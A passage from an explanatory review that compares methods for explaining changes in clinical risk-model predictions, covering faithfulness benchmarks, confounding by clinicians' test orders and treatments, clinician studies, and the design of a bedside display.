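One of Yadav and Subbian's observations is evidence about faithfulness. The CrossFormer can't use later measurements, so a prediction made at noon cannot depend on a reading from 1 p.m., and the correct attribution for that reading is zero. They report that occlusion and similar methods often assigned nonzero attributions to readings from after the prediction, so either the method or the software must be wrong. Any team whose model has this restriction can run the same check without judging what a good heat map looks like.

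The two studies' results differ most clearly on Dynamask. It produced some of the best-looking maps on HiRID, but in the Delta-XAI benchmark the cells it ranked lowest affected the prediction change more than those ranked lowest by any other method. ExtremalMask did better, with the fourth-highest difference score of the 15 methods.

The studies disagree partly because Yadav and Subbian explain single predictions, while Kim and colleagues explain changes over an hour. A slow fall in blood pressure overnight may be the main reason for a high risk at 6 a.m. but contribute almost nothing to the rise since 5 a.m. A map that highlights the whole night could therefore explain the prediction correctly but not the change. Still, I would give the benchmark more weight on faithfulness, because it at least measures how the model responds.

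### Simulated records with known answers

Simulated data seem to avoid these problems, because researchers decide which measurements determine the outcome and can check whether a method finds them. The FIT and WinIT teams tested their methods this way, using artificial spikes.

Researchers know how they made the data, but that doesn't tell them what the network learned. Jang and colleagues point out that a network isn't guaranteed to rely on the intended measurements. In the Switch-Feature dataset, one of the FIT team's hidden-state tests, the answer key marks only one of the three variables as correct at each moment, the one that the hidden state has made relevant. But the network can't see the hidden state and has to infer it from the levels of the variables, which differ between states. A good network may therefore use all three variables, and a faithful attribution that showed this would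 lose points.

Jang and colleagues' results show how much the two standards can differ. Precision here is the share of highlighted cells that are correct, and recall is the share of correct cells that the method highlights, both averaged over different cutoffs.

| Switch-Feature data | Precision | Recall | Cumulative prediction difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExtremalMask | 0.978 | 0.745 | 0.174 |
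| ContraLSP | 0.970 | 0.851 | 0.158 |
| TIMING | 0.926 | 0.434 | 0.208 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.918 | 0.433 | 0.196 |
| FIT | 0.522 | 0.437 | 0.106 |

The learned masks matched the answer key best, but TIMING and integrated gradients found cells that moved the network's prediction more. A method that does well on one simulated dataset can also do poorly on another. On a similar test with two hidden states, ExtremalMask's recall was 0.012.

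Kim and colleagues also used simulated data, but they scored the methods by deletion and didn't report whether the methods found the planted cause. On the delayed-spike data, WinIT had the highest difference score (427, against 318 for SWING). But deleting its lowest-ranked cells moved the prediction change by 398, compared with 3 for SWING. In its own team's test on similar data, which explained single predictions, WinIT had found the planted spike almost perfectly. A method can therefore look nearly perfect or badly flawed on similar data, depending on what it has to explain and how it is scored.

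A model written by hand, like the formula for pressure and lactate, is a better source of known answers because the tester knows exactly what it computes. Variables that aren't in the formula should get zero, and a method that claims completeness should give the right total. But knowing the formula doesn't determine how to divide a joint effect.

### An independent test of SWING

No independent team appears to have repeated the Delta-XAI benchmark on patient records. The closest to a replication is a test by Rajkumar and colleagues on simulated temperature readings from a data center. They explained 50 changes in an anomaly score, replaced up to eight of the highest-ranked cells with zeros (the average in their standardized data), and measured how much the score change shrank. A larger reduction is better, and a negative value means the change grew.

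| Method | Average reduction in the score change | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 0.0261 | −0.0103 to 0.0677 |
| Integrated gradients, zero reference | 0.0236 | −0.0149 to 0.0697 |
| LIME | 0.0106 | −0.0154 to 0.0453 |
| Integrated gradients, previous window as reference | 0.0061 | −0.0414 to 0.0533 |
| SWING | −0.0154 | −0.0588 to 0.0309 |

SWING came last of the five methods. In direct comparisons on the same 50 changes, it did worse than Kernel SHAP, LIME and zero-reference integrated gradients by margins that probably weren't due to chance, though Rajkumar and colleagues call the intervals for these margins exploratory. They conclude that their data do not support the claim that SWING is superior. But every interval in the table includes zero, so none of the five methods clearly reduced the score change.

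The test has the opposite bias to the Delta-XAI benchmark, because filling cells with zeros favors methods that use a zero reference. It also replaces the top cells together, so opposing effects can cancel. The team wrote its own version of SWING and did not show that it gives the same numbers as the original. In this version, references are five steps back instead of one, and paths skip most of the windows in between. The results come from one training run of one model, so they are weak evidence against using SWING in a hospital.

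SWING's lead over other attribution methods may depend on which values the test uses as replacements. Kim and colleagues report SWING's score with forward filling, zeros and averages, but don't report the other methods' scores with zeros or averages. Running SWING and zero-reference integrated gradients on the same patients, once with forward filling and once with zeros, would show whether SWING still leads when the replacement favors integrated gradients.

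## Judging whether an explanation is clinically useful

An attribution can pass every test of faithfulness and still mislead a doctor. The model learned from records of both what hospital staff did and how ill their patients were, so a faithful attribution reflects both.

### Tests that record somebody's worry

A laboratory result exists because someone ordered the test, and the order itself can carry more information than the result. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 272 common laboratory tests in the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of the tests, the mere presence of an order correlated with the odds of surviving three years, whatever the result was. For 118 of the 174 tests where they compared the two, the timing of orders predicted survival better than the results did. (Three-year survival across a whole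 hospital is a long way from hourly risk in intensive care, where staff order many tests by routine, so the effect there could be weaker.)

A widely used sepsis model shows what this does to a risk score. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined the Epic sepsis model, which updates its score every 20 minutes, on 77,582 hospitalizations in Michigan. They measured how well it ranked patients using three sets of predictions:

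| Predictions counted | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Only those before staff ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test | 0.47 |

Random guessing would score 0.50. In 85 percent of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered one of these tests or treatments before the patient met the criteria, so a model that uses the orders as input can appear to predict sepsis.

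Part of the drop occurs simply because earlier predictions have less data to go on. Kamran and colleagues checked this with a simple model that used no clinicians' orders. Its score also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's score fell by 0.15, compared with 0.09 for the simple model, so more than half of its drop may come from having to predict earlier.

Suppose a model like this raises a patient's score after a doctor orders a blood culture, and a faithful attribution identifies the order as the reason. The doctor learns nothing from this. A colleague on the next shift may be worse off, because the alert looks like independent confirmation of the first doctor's suspicion even though it is based on that suspicion.

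### Treatments that accompany risk

Hardt and colleagues give noradrenaline as an example of a treatment that is associated with a high risk without causing it. Doctors give it to patients in shock, who often die even though the drug makes death less likely.

A drug's effect on a model's score can differ widely from its effect on the patient, as an invented example shows. Suppose every patient in shock gets noradrenaline, and 40 percent of them die, but 60 percent would die without it. Other patients don't get the drug, and 10 percent of them die. A model whose only input is whether the drug is running would learn a risk of 0.40 with it and 0.10 without it. Deleting the drug from the record lowers the score by 0.30, so a faithful attribution gives noradrenaline +0.30. But for a patient in shock, the drug actually lowers the risk of death by 0.20. Adding blood pressure and lactate to the model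 would shrink the error, but only to the extent that those measurements capture how severe the shock is.

The link between a normal tidal volume of 500 ml and high risk is harder to recognize as a result of treatment decisions, because tidal volume looks like a measure of the patient's physiology. Hardt and colleagues found that the link remained even when they compared only patients on breathing tubes. This may be because doctors switch from a fixed volume to a fixed pressure as a patient gets better.

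Explaining the change in risk instead of its level removes some of this confounding, because temporal integrated gradients attribute none of the change to a volume that stayed the same. But suppose the patient was on a fixed pressure with a volume of 430 ml, got worse, and the doctor switched to a fixed volume of 500 ml. The explanation may then attribute the rise in risk to a reading that has just moved to a normal value. It may also attribute a rise in risk to starting noradrenaline, since that is a change too. Comparing a patient with their own past addresses confounding that was there all along, but not any that began since the review.

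Hardt and colleagues avoided the worst cases by excluding drugs from their explanations. They allowed only about 40 vital signs and laboratory tests, and left out some measurements that predictive models often use but doctors find hard to interpret, such as the variation in red blood cell size. Tidal volume is not on their list either.

### Forty alerts and three raters

Their study is also the most direct attempt to ask clinicians whether explanations of a rising risk make sense. It used MIMIC-III and the alert rule described earlier, under which predicted risk must rise at least 1.5-fold and reach at least 0.2. One intensive-care doctor and two medical students rated 40 of these alerts, together labeling more than 800 laboratory results and vital signs.

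For each alert, every method picked its three highest-weighted new results, from three different tests. The raters could read the patient's chart up to the review. They then saw the picks in random order and judged how likely each was to indicate that the patient had become worse since the review. Hardt and colleagues counted a pick as correct if it received one of the top two of five answers, "extremely likely" or "very likely". In the instructions, a breathing rate of 32 is rated "very likely", because staff record breathing rates unreliably, while a rise in lactate from 1.4 to 3 is rated "extremely likely".

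The last column of the table comes from a separate test on kidney injury.

| Method | Share of top three picks judged correct (95 percent interval) | Kidney injury: top pick correct |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal integrated gradients | 0.57 (0.47–0.68) | 0.55 |
| Odds ratio, time-restricted | 0.52 (0.42–0.62) | 0.53 |
| Rothman index, differenced | 0.52 (0.42–0.63) | 0.44 |
| Odds ratio, differenced | 0.52 (0.39–0.63) | 0.40 |
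| Smoothed discrete-time derivatives | 0.40 (0.30–0.50) | 0.47 |
| Attention, time-restricted | 0.33 (0.23–0.43) | 0.30 |
| Gradients, time-restricted | 0.31 (0.23–0.39) | 0.52 |
| Random recent results | 0.24 (0.16–0.33) | 0.10 |

Temporal integrated gradients, which start from the patient's results at the last review, clearly beat attention, plain gradients and random picks, whose intervals don't overlap with theirs. They did not clearly beat the odds ratios or the Rothman index. Attention's interval overlaps with that of random picks. Even with the best method, an average list of three results included one or two unconvincing ones.

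The intervals account for chance in which patients were sampled, but not for variation among the raters. That is a serious gap with only three raters, one doctor and two students. Hardt and colleagues do not report how often the three agreed.

The bigger problem is that the raters judged whether a result pointed to deterioration, which tests plausibility, not whether the result had changed the score. The odds ratio is calculated by counting past patients and doesn't describe any network, yet it scored 0.52. The alerts also came from a separate model. The study does show that some methods are better than others at finding new results that a clinician would take as bad news. That is useful for someone facing 40 new results, even if those results aren't why the alarm went off.

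An explanation could also do harm, because three alarming results chosen from 40 will make a false alert more convincing. Hardt and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether explanations help doctors recognize false alerts.

### A fever or a fall in pressure

For the patient with presumed sepsis, whose risk rose from 62.3 to 86.2 percent, the differenced odds ratio selected fever, low urine output and an oxygen level of 100 percent. The rater accepted the first two but not the oxygen level. An attending physician who reviewed the case suspected confounding, as with tidal volume, because an oxygen level that high is more common in patients on a ventilator.

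The raters accepted all three observations highlighted by temporal integrated gradients: the low urine output and the falls in diastolic and mean blood pressure. The attending physician concluded that the odds ratio is excellent at finding very abnormal values, while temporal integrated gradients seems better at finding changes from what is normal for the patient.

The difference between the two methods is a little less clear than that. The temperature had risen by two degrees, from 100.8°F, and urine output, which both methods picked, had already been low. Diastolic and mean pressure are two readings of the same blood pressure, so the three items on the winning list amount to two findings, and the scoring counts one of them twice. The scoring also doesn't penalize omissions. A doctor would probably want to see the fever, the fall in pressure and the low urine output together, but neither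 method listed all three.

### Kidney injury, where the answer is known

Hardt and colleagues ran a second test that needed no raters. They trained models to detect acute kidney injury, which they defined as a rise in creatinine of at least 0.3 mg/dl within 48 hours or six hours of low urine output. Because the definition uses only those two measurements, they counted an explanation as correct if its top-ranked item was any recent creatinine or urine value.

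On 100 positive cases, temporal integrated gradients again scored highest, at 0.55, but that is only two patients more than the odds ratio, at 0.53. Attention scored 0.30, too far below 0.55 for chance to explain the difference. Plain gradients scored 0.52, far better than in the mortality test, so a ranking from one task may not apply to another.

The best method's top pick was wrong in 45 of the 100 cases. The attributions may still have been faithful, because a network can learn to use other blood tests that change when kidneys fail, and a faithful attribution would then rank those tests highly. The test is also lenient in one way, because a normal creatinine value counts as correct, as well as the one that had just risen.

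### Studies of clinicians since 2024

No controlled study from 2024 to 2026 appears to have tested whether explaining a change in a risk score improves clinicians' decisions. The most similar studies either measure other outcomes or don't explain a change in the score.

*Clinician preferences for explainable AI in critical care* (2026) tested three ways to display a model's hourly Shapley-based attributions. The model uses hourly data to predict whether a patient will need a breathing tube. In an online survey of 206 clinicians, about 55 percent preferred a heat map that combined the patient's values with the attributions. Respondents answered 76 percent of the comprehension questions correctly with the heat map, compared with 92 percent for a force plot (a row of arrows showing what raises or lowers the risk) and 90 percent for a bar chart. A survey that asked only about preference would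 have missed that clinicians understood the most popular display less well than the others, at least on first sight.

*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring how explanations affect clinicians' judgment. In the study, 39 nurses and physicians saw five patients whom an LSTM had flagged as likely to die or need intensive care within 24 hours. They ranked the five features that mattered most, saw an explanation, and could then revise the ranking. On average, they changed 0.81 positions after an integrated-gradients attribution, 0.68 after a rule and 0.54 after a counterfactual. Attributions also raised their reported trust the most.

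Those changes show that clinicians pay attention to explanations, but the study had no correct ranking to compare with, so they don't show that explanations improve clinicians' thinking. All five patients were high-risk, and an expert had confirmed that they looked high-risk. More trust was therefore justified in every case, and the study can't show how the same explanations would affect clinicians when the alarm is false. Brown and colleagues cite earlier work in which explanations of wrong predictions made decisions worse. Their reference input was the median of 100 training records, so the attributions explained why a patient's risk was high compared with a typical patient's, not why it had gone up.

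In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) measured diagnostic accuracy. Sixteen clinicians in nephrology and obstetrics worked through cases with and without AICare, a system that plots a patient's risk over successive visits and lists the features that matter most. With AICare, their workload was significantly lower and their confidence significantly higher, but their accuracy and total time were about the same. Greater confidence without greater accuracy is not obviously a benefit. AICare also includes written recommendations from a language model and comparisons with other patients, so the effects of each part can't be separated.

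Clinicians' behavior can also differ from what they report. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) put 19 intensive-care physicians in a simulation suite with a mannequin and a screen that showed treatment advice, some of it deliberately unsafe, next to four explanations. If explanations help doctors catch bad advice, doctors should look at them more when the advice is bad. The physicians looked at the screen more when the advice was unsafe, with 962 fixations on average against 704 for safe advice, but nearly all of the extra fixations were on the advice itself. Each explanation got 94 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe, a difference that a sample of 19 is too small to confirm or rule out. The physicians rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but their ratings of individual explanations did not correlate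 with how much they looked at them.

The best design to copy is that of Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, although their trial did not test explanations of this kind. They randomized 228 critical-care physicians to one of three forms of advice on difficult sepsis cases. Five experts had scored every possible treatment beforehand.

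| What the physician saw | Optimal decisions | If they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three did significantly better than no advice. But physicians who saw a single recommendation did much better than the recommendation itself, often by choosing a treatment close to it. A few wrote that the advice made them think harder about the patient. Testing only an explanation's accuracy would miss an effect like this, whether it helped or hurt.

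A trial of temporal explanations could use the same method. Researchers would show every physician the same alerts, some of them false, and randomize whether the alert came alone, with an explanation of the current risk, or with an explanation of the change. Experts would score the possible responses in advance. A trial with live alerts would need far more cases, because most alerts have little effect on what clinicians do. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (2026), a review, cites a survey in which 30 percent of nurses and 9 percent of other providers said a sepsis alert had changed what they did. Detecting a rise from 9 to 12 percent would take roughly 1,600 alerts in each group.

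### What the screen should say

Until someone runs such a trial, the design of a bedside display has to rest on the known ways of misreading an attribution, and on what clinicians say they can read. For the invented patient with falling pressure and rising lactate, it might look like this:

| Since the 8 a.m. review | |
|---|---|
| Risk of dying during this stay | Rose from 10% to 60% |
| Blood pressure 85 → 65, with lactate 2 → 4 | Together raised the risk by 50 points |
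| Older data, new test orders and time passing | No effect |

The heading gives the time interval. Without it, a doctor who last saw the patient at noon could mistake an old change for a new one.

Showing the earlier values next to the current ones makes it clear that the reference is the patient's own state at that review. *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* (2026) recommends showing measured values and their normal range next to the attributions. The normal range helps but isn't enough. For the sepsis patient, a mean pressure of 74 was alarming mainly because it had fallen from 95.

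An explanation should say in words whether a feature raised or lowered the predicted risk. *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, a 2026 review of clinicians' views, found that clinicians prefer whole-number percentages and find decimals, negative values and totals that don't reach 100 percent confusing. "Lowered the risk by 5 points" avoids the minus sign, which some readers could take for bad news. The review also found that clinicians want features grouped and in order of contribution, and 30 of Brown and colleagues' 39 participants wanted only the top few. If the display leaves out smaller contributions, it needs a line for the rest so that the numbers still add up.

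The display also has to make clear that an attribution is not a cause. A fixed line could read, "These are the changes the model responded to. Correcting them may not lower the patient's risk." Busy staff may stop reading a line that never changes, so the layout should also put drugs and test orders under their own heading, such as "What staff did", apart from vital signs and results. Otherwise "noradrenaline started: raised the risk by 30 points" would appear directly below a fall in blood pressure, and someone could read it as a reason to stop the drug.
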